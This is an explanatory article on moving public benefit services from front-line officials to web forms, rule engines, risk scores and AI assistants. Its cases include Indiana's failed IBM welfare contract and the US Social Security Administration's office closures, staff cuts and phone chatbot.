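# Online portals, AI assistants and front-line civil servants in the delivery of public services

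## What front-line officials do, and what replaces them

Front-line officials are public employees who deal with citizens directly and apply general rules to particular cases. In a benefits office, they include the clerks who answer questions at the counter and the caseworkers who decide or guide individual claims. Governments began moving parts of this work onto computers in the 1960s, and the internet later let them pass other parts to citizens. More recently, they have added AI assistants, which use language models to answer questions in ordinary language, and AI agents, which also take actions such as filling in a form or changing a record.

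Moving public services away from front-line officials affects who gets a benefit, how often agencies decide wrongly, who answers for the mistakes and how people are treated. Ten cases from 2006 to 2026 are relevant to these effects: Indiana's welfare call centres, the offices and phone lines of the US Social Security Administration, biometric identification in Indian welfare, digital services in Denmark and Estonia, Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, care assessments in Australia, food assistance in American states, the assistants GOV.UK Chat and MyCity, and AI agents that act for citizens and agencies.

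### One claim, from first question to appeal

Suppose a cleaner loses half her hours and goes to a benefits office to ask for help with her rent. VaView's *Eligibility Interviewers, Government Programs* lists the tasks of American officials who handle such requests. These include answering questions, explaining legal rights, checking facts with employers, and starting the procedure that grants, changes or ends assistance.

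The official first finds out what the applicant needs. She has asked about the wrong benefit, so the official tells her about the one that fits and a second she had never heard of. The official notices that a payslip is missing and says that a letter from her employer will do, then verifies her account by calling the employer and checking the population register. Next, the official has to use judgment, because the rule depends on "normal weekly income" and her hours change every week, so someone must decide which weeks count as normal.

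She has also applied eleven days late, because she was in hospital. The regulations allow late claims for good cause, and the official accepts hers. Scholars use the word "discretion" for this freedom to choose how a rule applies to a particular person. When the award is less than she expected, the official explains the sum and tells her how to appeal. If she appeals, a different official reads the file afresh and can change the decision. She is also the third cleaner that month to have trouble with the same question on the form, so the official mentions it to a supervisor, who may get the form changed.

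Some months later the office calls her in for recertification, the periodic check that she still qualifies. If she misses the interview, the office may stop her payments through a procedural denial, which is a refusal for a missed step, without finding her ineligible.

All this describes a good official on a quiet day.

### What each kind of software takes over

A web form shifts the early steps to the claimant. The cleaner finds the right page, types in her details and scans her papers, work that a caseworker used to do with her. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, calls this transfer of tasks from paid staff to unpaid users "heteromation". The software behind the form can flag an empty box or an impossible date, but it will usually let her apply for the wrong benefit.

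A rule engine, or expert system in older usage, is a program that holds the benefit rules as if/then statements, such as "if income is below one figure and rent is above another, then pay this amount." It can use the claimant's entries to produce an automated decision, which is one made by software without an official judging the case.

A statistical risk score determines which claims officials examine closely, not who is eligible. An analyst works out which features went with fraud or mistakes in thousands of past claims, then uses those features to score each new claim. The officials who receive the flagged claims are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when they should question it.

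AI assistants followed a simpler kind of chatbot, which matches keywords in a question to answers that staff wrote beforehand. The Roosevelt Institute reports that the state of Georgia prepared 30 pairs of questions and answers, which covered the great majority of what people asked. Such answers are dependable, but people describe their problems in more ways than a keyword list can cover. An assistant built on a language model handles far more phrasings, but it writes each reply on the spot, so nobody has checked the reply before the citizen reads it. An AI agent with access to an agency's records can also request a missing payslip, query the employer, calculate the award and send the letter.

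| Step | Web form | Rule engine | Risk score | AI assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Fixed guidance | – | – | Answers questions | Answers with the claimant's record to hand |
| Spot missing papers | Flags empty boxes | Flags missing data | – | Lists what to bring | Checks the file, requests papers |
| Verify | – | Matches entries against registers | Selects claims for checking | – | Queries registers and employers |
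| Judge | – | Applies fixed rules | – | Can advise an official | Can propose or issue a decision |
| Make exceptions | – | Only those foreseen in the code | – | Can mention that exceptions exist | Can weigh unforeseen facts, if the agency permits |
| Explain | Standard text | Standard paragraphs | A number, often without reasons | Plain words, possibly wrong | Plain words, possibly wrong |
| Handle an appeal | Receives the objection | Recalculates on corrected data | – | Helps the claimant draft it | Drafts and files it, or prepares the agency's reply |
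| Report faults upward | Counts where people give up | Logs failed cases | – | Logs recurring questions | Can compile and pass on complaints |

The tools differ most in how they handle exceptions. A rule engine can excuse the cleaner's late claim if its programmers foresaw hospital stays. Otherwise, she needs an official who can override the system, replacing its output with their own judgment. Unlike older software, a language model can process her account of the hospital stay in her own words. Whether to let it act on that account depends on how much authority it should have, as well as on how capable it is.

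### Discretion at the counter

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of how officials use their discretion. Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats" are public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, including police officers, teachers, judges and welfare clerks. He argued that these workers make policy. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but staff and hours are limited, while demand for a free service has no natural limit. Officials therefore have to process people in bulk, and the shortcuts they invent to do this together determine the service the public gets from an agency.

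Many front-line officials ration the service. One New York welfare office shut its doors at noon to avoid admitting more applicants for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) than its staff could process that day. The city also cut acceptance rates for new welfare cases at seven centres by 17 percent by scrutinising applications more closely, requiring more documents and asking more questions.

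Stricter rules do not reliably constrain officials. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants, so they told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed everyone else routinely. They also mislaid so many files that they could favour an applicant by finding that person's file.

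Lipsky still thought that discretion would stay. He argued that some situations are too complicated for programmed instructions, and that some call for a response to the human being involved. He also thought discretion lends the welfare state legitimacy, because it encourages clients to believe that the worker in front of them can help. Language models weaken the argument from complexity, since they can work from a person's free-text account of complicated circumstances. They weaken the argument from legitimacy much less, because it depends on what citizens think an official is for.

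### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes agencies in which the official had nearly disappeared. Its main example is the Dutch student grants office. In the office's early decades, officials knew their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave one young woman less than a man would have received because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw another student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

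Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But an agency that automates one step has to standardise the step before it. Printed decisions require fixed categories, the categories require fixed criteria, and the criteria determine which facts the staff collect. By the early 1980s officials were pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986 they mostly typed in data from forms, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Later, students entered the data themselves.

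Bovens and Zouridis use the term "screen-level bureaucracy" for an agency whose staff work through such screens, and "system-level bureaucracy" for one whose software handles routine cases from start to finish. Discretion survives in both, but much of it moves to the programmers and legal staff who turn the statute into code. They have to decide what its vague terms mean, and they never meet a claimant. In the student grants system, they coded the rules on travel expenses according to a reading of the law that the administrative court later rejected. A misreading in code affects every claimant rather than just one caseworker's files, although the agency can in principle correct it for every claimant too.

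Wrong decisions are harder to correct in practice. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) examines two large Dutch systems, one for child benefit and one for income tax. Even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Staff who withdrew a wrong decision could not always delete the entry it had left, only attach a note to it, and other agencies used the same data. Computers made 77 percent of the child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90 percent of 11 million tax returns a year. Tax officials saw only the remaining returns, which fraud-risk rules had picked out.

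The thesis concerns "decision factories" that handle thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and it fits statutes with if/then rules better than statutes that require an official to weigh interests. Later research has complicated it. One study reviewed by Zouridis and colleagues found that inspectors behaved strategically to protect their discretion. Another found that discretion in automated agencies was hidden more than removed, and that reports and work instructions had replaced personal contact between front-line staff and the people who write the rules. If so, the cleaner's badly worded question may never reach anyone who can change it.

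Bovens and Zouridis worried most about rigidity. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system, the law allows no reduction. They proposed hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules where the result would be plainly unjust, along with parliamentary review of the software and publication of its decision trees.

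### Administrative burden and take-up

Administrative burden is the learning, paperwork, time and stress a citizen faces in getting a service. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For the cleaner, working out which benefit exists for someone like her is a learning cost, while scanning payslips and attending interviews are compliance costs. The psychological costs are the stigma of asking, the stress, and the sense of losing control over her own affairs. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) adds that the people with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most to get past these obstacles.

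The effect shows in take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Moynihan and colleagues collected American estimates, now old, ranging from nearly 100 percent for Social Security pensions to about two-thirds for food stamps and 30 to 60 percent for unemployment insurance. They attribute the gap to means-testing, because a programme for poor people needs paperwork to separate the eligible from the ineligible. Ignorance also matters. Of the people entitled to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, 43 percent did not know it existed. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41 percent among those who had not at first claimed.

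Software can shift administrative burden from citizens to the state or from the state to citizens. In the Dutch child benefit system, the municipality registers a birth, the agency prepares the application, and the parents only check it. A web form that replaces a caseworker shifts work to the applicant. Averages can hide this difference. Herd and Moynihan found in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* that the average burden in US social programmes fell over 30 years, while inequality in who bears it grew.

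Some burdens protect public money, and Moynihan and colleagues do not treat burden as bad in itself, but they argue that politicians use it as a policy tool. A government that wants fewer people on a programme can lengthen the form instead of changing the law, and few voters will notice. A designer who decides how many documents an online claim requires is therefore making the same kind of choice, whether or not anyone meant it as policy.

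### Two kinds of error

An agency makes an exclusion error when it refuses, cuts off or underpays an eligible person. It makes an inclusion error when it pays an ineligible person or overpays an eligible one. Official error rates often add the two together, which can hide how much of the total comes from each.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible. A strict office refuses 80 eligible people and pays 20 ineligible ones, while a lenient office refuses 20 eligible people and pays 80 ineligible ones. Both offices make 100 mistakes, so both report an error rate of 10 percent.

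| | Strict office | Lenient office |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Ineligible people paid | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Owed but not paid, at $500 a month each | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Paid but not owed, at $500 a month each | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Suppose the strict office now replaces its counter with a web form so awkward that 200 of the eligible people give up before they send it. That leaves 800 applicants, 600 of them eligible. The office judges claims as it did before, refusing 60 eligible people and paying 20 ineligible ones. Its error rate is still 10 percent, or 80 mistakes in 800 claims, because the rate doesn't count the 200 people who gave up. But the office now pays 540 eligible people instead of 720, and take-up among the original 800 eligible people has fallen from 90 percent to 67.5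 percent.

Procedural denials can be missing from an agency's error count. If an office refuses an eligible woman over a missing payslip and counts the refusal as correct, it records no error. Easier access also doesn't always mean more mistakes. Fannin (2025), in *Can reducing administrative burdens increase benefit amounts?*, found that letting American food assistance recipients report less between eligibility checks lowered payment error rates and raised benefits.

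### The case for software and the case for officials

In *Digital Discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles from 1998 to 2017 and concluded that moving discretion into technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. Roughly, citizens may be treated more equally but get less attention as individuals.

Equal treatment is the best argument for automation. A rule engine does not treat young women differently because they can sew, and Bovens and Zouridis remark that it will not look out of the window to see who came by car. They also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. Most errors in that research occurred where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily, so an agency that automates half a decision may do worse than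 one that automates all of it. Equal treatment under a wrong rule also wrongs everyone in the same way, so automation may fix one bias in place for everyone rather than remove bias from decisions.

Software also delivers services quickly, without bribery or bad temper. Temper matters because, as Lipsky describes, court staff silence confused defendants with a hostile reply, and people seem to judge a service by whether it treated them with respect. Claimants can use a website at midnight, but those with jobs lose wages when they have to visit an office that opens only during the working day. Evaluations need to test who gets the faster service, and how much of the time saved by an agency is spent by its claimants instead.

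One argument for front-line officials is that they can notice a question a claimant did not know to ask and make an exception that no programmer foresaw. Not every official will do this, and the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, writing for Rorotoko, argues that many cope with the pressure of the work by narrowing their idea of what the job demands. A fair comparison would assess the software against the officials an agency actually has, with their current caseloads, and identify which claimants lose out when in-person counters close.

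Officials can also be held accountable for what they do. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability works because people care about their rank, income and liberty, and so respond to penalties. An AI system has no such concerns, so responsibility can be lost between the software and the staff around it, in what they call an "ethics sink". They attribute this to bad design and argue that an agency can avoid it by keeping clear lines of human responsibility and making sure that staff can verify the system's work. Whether agencies do so, and whether a wronged citizen can find the person responsible, are empirical questions.

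Schmitz and Bryson also draw on Zacka to argue that officials differ in their moral outlook, so among many of them some will question an instruction or blow the whistle. Copies of one system lack this variety, and better technology does not change that. But the independence that lets an official resist an unlawful order also let Boston's housing staff defeat a lawful order meant to end segregation. The value of this independence as a safeguard depends on how often officials refuse unlawful instructions.

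## Indiana, 2006 to 2009: call centres and web forms in place of caseworkers

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to change how residents claimed food stamps (now the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), Medicaid, and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a small cash benefit for poor families with children. People would apply on a website or by phone and would no longer have their own caseworker. Indiana cancelled the contract after three years, when the new system had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. The other 33 kept the old arrangement, which later allowed economists to compare the two groups.

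### The aims and the rollout

Governor Mitch Daniels called the existing arrangement "America's worst welfare system". In *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp*, a ruling in the later dispute over the contract, Chief Judge Vaidik (2014) recounts the state's reasons for the change. Indiana had the country's worst record of moving people from welfare into work, and analysts had found that clients were making more than two million unnecessary trips a year. The contract promised accurate and timely decisions, easier access and more clients in work. The state also wanted less fraud and lower administrative costs.

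Officials suspected that personal relationships between caseworkers and clients invited fraud. One caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash. But on errors and take-up, the old system was much closer to average than the governor's description suggests. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found that Indiana's SNAP error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average, and lower than those of Ohio and Michigan. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who examined the project in The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* and later in a book, adds that 74 percent of eligible people were getting food stamps, which put Indiana 16th among the states.

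The state kept the final decision on eligibility and handed most of the other work to IBM and its partners. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors in March 2007. The new system started in 12 north-central counties in October 2007 and expanded to 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. These 59 counties had 48 percent of the state's caseload. Planners had left the most populous areas for later, so Indianapolis never switched.

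Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009 and agreed a corrective plan with IBM in July. It ended the contract that December and moved to a "hybrid" system. This combined the call centre with the older face-to-face model (The Indiana Lawyer, *Long-running IBM suit against state back before COA*). Eligibility decisions went back to local offices.

The IBM system that Wu and Meyer call "automation" made few automated decisions. Software booked interviews and assigned tasks, and people still judged the claims. The main loss was that claimants no longer had one official who followed their claim from start to finish.

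### How a claim went wrong

Before the change, each caseworker looked after a set list of families. According to Judge Bailey (2010) in *Perdue v. Murphy*, caseworkers interviewed their clients, processed changes, answered questions and usually had the paper file to hand. The new system split that job into tasks and put them in a computerised queue. Whoever was free took the next task, so a claimant spoke to a different person on every call.

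"It's all piecework now," a retired caseworker told The Nation. The workers had also lost the authority to act on their own initiative to help a client prove a claim, as the cleaner's official did by ringing her employer. Eubanks acknowledges that until the 1960s, white caseworkers also used such authority to exclude African-American families, through subjective rules about "suitable homes".

The computer set a time for each client's interview, usually a phone call, and the agency sent a notice by post. A client who missed the interview and did not rebook in time lost the claim. But the call centres were overwhelmed from the start, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. This is a recurring problem in American food assistance. In Muncie, people waited on hold for 20 or 30 minutes, ran out of mobile phone minutes and then could not take the return call.

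Many applicants had no internet at home and went to libraries or clinics for help with the online form. The libraries and clinics got little or no money or training for this work. Muncie's library was laying off staff, so its librarians trained volunteers to help. The volunteers sometimes had to read out questions about an applicant's mental health and type in the answers.

Clients also had to resubmit documents that the agency already held as hard copies, because it wanted a paperless system. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that sued the state over its refusals, said each claim could involve up to 20 or 30 documents. People in Muncie faxed theirs to a processing centre 40 miles away, which advocates called "the black hole in Marion" because so many documents disappeared there. Wu and Meyer, drawing on Eubanks's book, report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly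 283,000 missing ones by early 2009.

One missing document was enough for a refusal, so even a low rate of loss could lead to many refusals. Bailey cites an estimate that staff never matched 1.2 percent of documents to a case. If each document independently had that chance of being lost, the chance of at least one going missing would be 21 percent for a claimant who sent 20 documents and 30 percent for one who sent 30. Pages faxed together probably went missing together, which would lower these figures.

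Staff then tended to treat a gap in the file as the claimant's fault. The agency recorded a reason code and sent a letter, which might say only that the claimant was not eligible because of "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". The claimants' lawyers said this could be wrong because the agency might have lost the document, asked for one it had no right to demand, rejected an adequate substitute, or never properly asked for it. A claimant could not tell from the letter which of these had happened, or even which document was missing.

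Performance targets also led to refusals. According to Wu and Meyer, call centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended refusing a claim early, because a refused claim no longer counted as late. They then told the applicant to reapply or appeal, and either could take months.

### What the courts said about the letters

Sheila Perdue, who had severe hearing loss, received food stamps and Medicaid. In December 2007 she had a phone interview to renew her benefits, but she struggled to hear the questions. The interviewer refused her request to meet in person. She took her papers to a nearby help centre, where nobody would help her with the forms. She filled them in as best she could, and the state stopped her benefits.

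Perdue and other claimants sued. Justice Dickson (2012) wrote for the Indiana Supreme Court in *Perdue v. Gargano* that the refusal letters violated the US Constitution's due process guarantee. Benefits count as property, so a state that takes them away must explain why in enough detail for the person to contest it. The reason codes gave a conclusion without the facts behind it. The state argued that claimants had already received a checklist of the documents they needed, but the court replied that a list sent before a decision cannot explain the decision. The court also relied on an earlier federal ruling that people tend to assume an agency's figures are right, so many mistakes go uncorrected without an explanation.

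The state won on other points. Two lower courts had held that federal law let it deny food stamps only to people who *refused* to cooperate, which would have protected anyone who missed a step. The Supreme Court held that failing to cooperate was enough. It also ruled that the agency had to accommodate Perdue's disability but did not have to give her a caseworker. Indiana could therefore keep denying benefits on procedural grounds, but it had to explain those denials better.

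### How many people lost benefits

Eubanks reports that more than a million residents had lost benefits or failed to get them by 2009, and that denials were 54 percent higher than in the previous three years. It is unclear from these figures how much of the rise the new system caused, because a recession had begun, which would tend to increase applications and therefore refusals, including correct ones.

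Wu and Meyer dealt with this problem through a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in enrolment in the counties that switched and subtracted the change over the same months in the counties that did not. In simplified form, their main equation is:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × switched + population controls

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as higher poverty in the counties that switched. The month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole state at once, such as the recession. "Switched" is 1 once the system has reached a county and 0 before, so β is roughly the proportional change in enrolment due to the switch. The study used state records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to their federal tax records. It left out the two most populous counties, which were unlike any of the counties that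 switched.

The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Food stamp enrolment had changed almost in parallel in both for 18 years. The estimates barely changed when Wu and Meyer dropped 26 flooded counties or added border counties in neighbouring states to the comparison. They also looked at programmes that IBM did not handle. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, hardly changed. But the number of people on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2 to 3 percent. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers had been telling clients about other programmes, and that some people never heard of these programmes once the caseworkers had gone.

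| | TANF | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between eligibility checks | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
| Recipients still enrolled a year after joining | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| Fall in enrolment one year after the switch | 24% | 15% | 4% |
| Rise in the share leaving each month, in percentage points | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Shortfall six years after the switch | None | 3% (not significant) | 2% |

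Over three years, SNAP enrolment fell 8.3 percentage points more in counties with above-median poverty than in other counties. It also fell more in counties with low unemployment, probably because more of their recipients had wages to document.

Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the switched counties four years after Indiana had scrapped the system. This is the least certain of the findings. IBM switched whole regions at a time, and neighbouring counties may have shared other shocks. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the Medicaid estimates were no longer statistically significant, while the SNAP estimates remained significant, though less strongly. The National Bureau of Economic Research lists the study only as a 2023 working paper, with no journal version.

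### Why the same system hurt three programmes unequally

The switch reduced the monthly rate of new entries by similar amounts in all three programmes. The programmes differed mainly in how many existing recipients they lost, and recertification seems to explain much of this difference. If each check wrongly drops one eligible person in ten, a programme with one check a year loses 10 percent of its eligible recipients, while one with two loses 19 percent. TANF recipients also had to report every change in income between checks, which gave the agency more chances to lose a document.

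TANF families were also poorer than people on Medicaid, so they might have coped worse with any system. Wu and Meyer tested this on people who were receiving TANF, SNAP and Medicaid just before the first counties switched. Over the next three years the switch cut this group's TANF enrolment by 11.5 percent and its SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, but left its Medicaid enrolment almost unchanged. Since these were the same people, the difference must lie mostly in the programmes.

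The length of the interval may be only part of the reason. Hospitals and clinics have a financial interest in keeping patients on Medicaid and may help with the forms, whereas TANF exists partly to move people off welfare. The study cannot show how much each of these mattered.

### Hassle as a screen

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that hassle can help an agency target benefits, because the agency cannot easily observe need. Suppose a benefit is worth $100 and takes five hours to claim. Someone who can earn $25 an hour would give up $125 to claim it and so doesn't apply, while someone who can earn $8 an hour would give up only $40 and does. The time required screens out the higher earner without an investigation, so the agency can spend more on the person who needs it. The drawback is that the poorer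 person wastes five hours.

The argument holds only if poor people can complete the process when they choose to spend the time. If the neediest people struggle most with paperwork, as Herd and Moynihan suggest, the same hassle will screen them out instead.

Indiana's records support the first view for new applicants. People who joined SNAP in the switched counties had incomes 8.9 percent lower and a disability rate 6.7 percent higher than expected from the comparison. The incomes came from tax records for 2005 to 2007, so the switch had hardly affected them. If new recipients were poorer than before, the people who gave up or failed to enrol must have been better off.

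The result was the opposite at recertification, when the system removed people in greater need. People who left SNAP in the switched counties had incomes 7.9 percent lower than the comparison would predict and a disability rate 5.1 percent higher, and they had been receiving larger benefits. The pattern was similar for TANF and Medicaid, though less clear.

Wu and Meyer reconcile the two results by arguing that hassle drives out both the least needy, for whom the benefit isn't worth the trouble, and the most needy, who cannot manage the process. First-time applicants include many of the least needy, such as workers between jobs who expect a wage next month. People due for recertification have already got through the process once and tend to depend on the benefit, so those who drop out more often do so because they cannot manage the process.

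Research elsewhere partly supports this. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied SNAP recipients who received earlier or later interview dates. A later date, which left less time to rebook a missed interview, cut successful recertification by 22 percent. The date would have made no difference if recertification removed only ineligible people. They also found that the people who lost benefits for this reason were about as needy as the average recipient. This result is milder than Indiana's, but it also gives no support to the idea that hassle at recertification helps identify the needy.

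Less needy people can still be eligible. Some of the people Indiana's system deterred probably were ineligible, because the share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in the state after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. By reducing these inclusion errors, the system may have done what Daniels wanted, but it also added exclusion errors, which fell mainly on needier people. A Medicaid lawyer in Bloomington told The Nation that the system seemed set up "to play gotcha", and Eubanks took the underlying rule to be that refusing ten eligible people is better than paying one who is ineligible. That rule was not written into the contract but followed from refusing every claim with a gap in its file.

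### Automation, privatisation or bad management

Wu and Meyer could measure only the combined effect of the changes Indiana made together, but the timing gives some evidence about privatisation. The contractors took over about 70 percent of the agency's staff seven months before the first counties switched to the remote system, so the comparison counties probably had privatised staff too. If so, a change of employer alone cannot explain the gap between the two groups. But the contractors' targets and their management of the call centres came with the remote system, and no comparison within Indiana can separate their effects from those of the technology.

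Bad management clearly caused some of the damage. SNAP enrolment in the switched counties began to recover around the time of the corrective plan, while IBM was still running the remote system. Better staffing and training from the start might have prevented much of the loss. States can also offer remote claiming without a collapse of this kind. By 2016 every state had online applications, call centres or phone interviews for SNAP, up from ten in 2002.

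Eubanks thinks the failure was predictable, because two states had already tried something similar. Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004 and cut its welfare staff by 40 percent. In Texas a contractor wrongly ended Medicaid for 6,000 children, and the state cancelled the contract in 2007. Indiana had modelled its system on Texas's and went ahead that same year. These cases make bad luck an unlikely explanation for Indiana's failure, but they don't show how much of it was due to the technology, because officials in Florida and Texas had also cut back the help that claimants could get from staff.

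Eubanks also asks whether the state intended people to lose benefits. She points to the emphasis on fraud and the lack of tolerance for mistakes on forms. This is some evidence of intent, but the contract also promised better access. The enrolment records do not show what happened to people after they left the rolls, and Wu and Meyer leave open whether those who dropped out found more work, turned to other help or went without.

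### Who paid for the failure

Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. After a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer ruled in 2012 that the state had failed to prove a material breach of contract. Law360 (2012) quoted him as saying, "Neither party deserves to win this case." He left the state owing IBM $52 million.

Higher courts disagreed about the breach. The Indiana Supreme Court held that IBM had repeatedly missed its timeliness targets, according to Case Clips' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), a summary from the state's court administration. IBM blamed the recession, natural disasters and a surge of applications to a new state health plan. The court rejected these defences because the contract gave IBM ways to deal with such pressures.

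The trial court then set the state's damages at $128 million. It deducted the fees Indiana still owed for equipment and for taking over subcontracts, and ordered IBM to pay about $78 million. Justice David (2019) upheld that judgment in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*. The claimants were not parties to the case, so the money went to the state.

Of the $128 million, $125 million covered the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system. Justice Slaughter dissented on this point, arguing that IBM had agreed to build a centralised system without face-to-face meetings and that the state was charging the company for the additional offices and staff of a different, more expensive one.

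## Social Security in the United States: office closings, staff cuts and automated phone lines

In Indiana, researchers could not separate the effect of losing local help from the effects of the other changes. They have come closer to doing so with the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that pays American pensions and disability benefits. The SSA has more than 1,200 field offices and has closed some over the years without changing who judges disability claims. Since January 2025 it has also cut about 14 percent of its staff and moved more of its work to a website and automated phone lines. The SSA reports the best service in its history, while people who help claimants say the agency has become much harder to deal with.

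### What happens when a field office closes

The SSA pays two disability benefits, which have the same medical rules. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) is for people who have worked long enough to qualify, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is for people with little money. Field office staff help people apply, check their work record or income, and often gather their medical records. They then pass the claim to a state office, where an examiner decides whether the person meets the medical rules. When a field office closes, applicants lose nearby help, but state examiners still make the medical decision.

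Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used these closings to measure the value of the help. They used the same method as Wu and Meyer in Indiana, comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Areas that lose an office at some point are probably more like each other than like areas that never do, and Deshpande and Li present evidence that the timing of the closings was effectively random.

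After a closing, disability applications from the surrounding area fell by 10 percent, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. If 1,000 people used to apply in an area and 400 succeeded, then after the closing 900 apply and 336 succeed, a loss of 100 applications and 64 awards. If the closing didn't change the outcomes of those who still apply, 64 percent of the people who gave up would have qualified, compared with 40 percent of applicants in general. Some of the 64 may instead have applied and failed because nobody helped them collect their records, but they too lost benefits they would have received.

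The argument that hassle screens out less deserving applicants predicts the opposite. The comparison assumes that examiners' decisions accurately measure who deserves the benefit, but the losses were largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. An earlier version, Deshpande and Li (2017), also reports this pattern for people with low past earnings. Better-off applicants hurried to apply before their office closed, and some used the website afterwards. Poorer and less educated applicants did neither, and those who needed SSI could not apply online.

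The 2017 version attributes 72 percent of the fall in applications to congestion at the neighbouring offices that took on the extra clients. Walk-in waits there rose by 4.4 minutes and processing times by three days. Applications also fell among those offices' existing clients, who had no further to travel than before. The 2017 version attributes another 24 percent of the fall to the trouble of switching to a different office, and only 3 percent to distance, although a closing added about 10 minutes to the drive to an office and 36 minutes to the journey by public transport.

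Deshpande and Li point out that most people contacted their local office by phone, where distance makes no difference but a busy office is slow to answer. This may explain why four minutes in a waiting room mattered more than a longer journey. They also used waits and processing times as signs of how busy an office was, so the 72 percent may include other effects of overwork, such as staff having less time to help with a form. If so, an agency could cause much of the same harm by cutting an office's staff without closing it, and could undo some of the harm by answering the phone faster.

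Closings may affect other benefits differently. *The effects of field office closures on social assistance take-up and targeting* found that office closings reduced welfare caseloads by 11.5 percent. There was no statistically significant fall in disability assistance, and little change in which groups received help. In both studies, people lost benefits when offices closed, but Deshpande and Li's finding about who loses them may not hold for every programme.

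### Fewer staff and more appointments

In early 2025 the new Trump administration set out to shrink the SSA. It offered employees months of paid leave or a cash payment to resign, and threatened mass layoffs if too few accepted (CBPP, *Reassignment Won't Fix the Largest-Ever Social Security Staffing Cut*). The agency had 56,645 full-time permanent employees in fiscal 2024 and 48,430 by April 2026. About half of the lost jobs dealt with the public (Bramwell 2026, *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025*).

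Because employees chose whether to leave, some offices lost more staff than others. SOC (2025), a research group linked to trade unions, found that over 30 percent of field offices had lost at least a tenth of their staff in a year, even before the largest departures. Total field office staff fell by only 5 percent between fiscal 2024 and April 2026. But from July 2025, about 1,000 of them a day, or roughly 4 percent, were answering the national phone line instead of serving their own office's clients.

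According to *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026), ten offices in May 2026 had closed until further notice or admitted only people with appointments. *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano's vow* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in July Democratic senators accused the SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, of turning people away.

In January 2025, just before the change of government, the Social Security Administration began asking visitors to make appointments. Between October 2023 and April 2024, about 5 percent of visitors had an appointment. Two years later, according to the agency, the share was 33 percent and the average wait in a field office had fallen from 30 minutes to 21.

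Most of that improvement seems to come from the growing share of visitors with appointments, who wait only about 6 minutes. If the agency's figure is an average over all visitors, the wait for people without an appointment fell only from about 31 minutes to 28. The average also leaves out the time between booking an appointment and the visit.

### The phone bot and the digital-first strategy

The SSA moved its national phone line to a new system in August 2024. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) that the system includes a chatbot with responses to 74 frequently asked questions. Callers speak to the chatbot in their own words, but its answers are fixed. Like Georgia's keyword chatbot, it cannot work out what applies to a caller's circumstances.

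KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former SSA employee, who wanted to know how to stop the agency from overpaying his son and later demanding the money back. The bot gave him generic answers to questions he hadn't asked until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person. The agency had tested a similar bot under President Biden but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, its chief information officer at the time, said her team had first wanted to clean up the policy information behind the answers.

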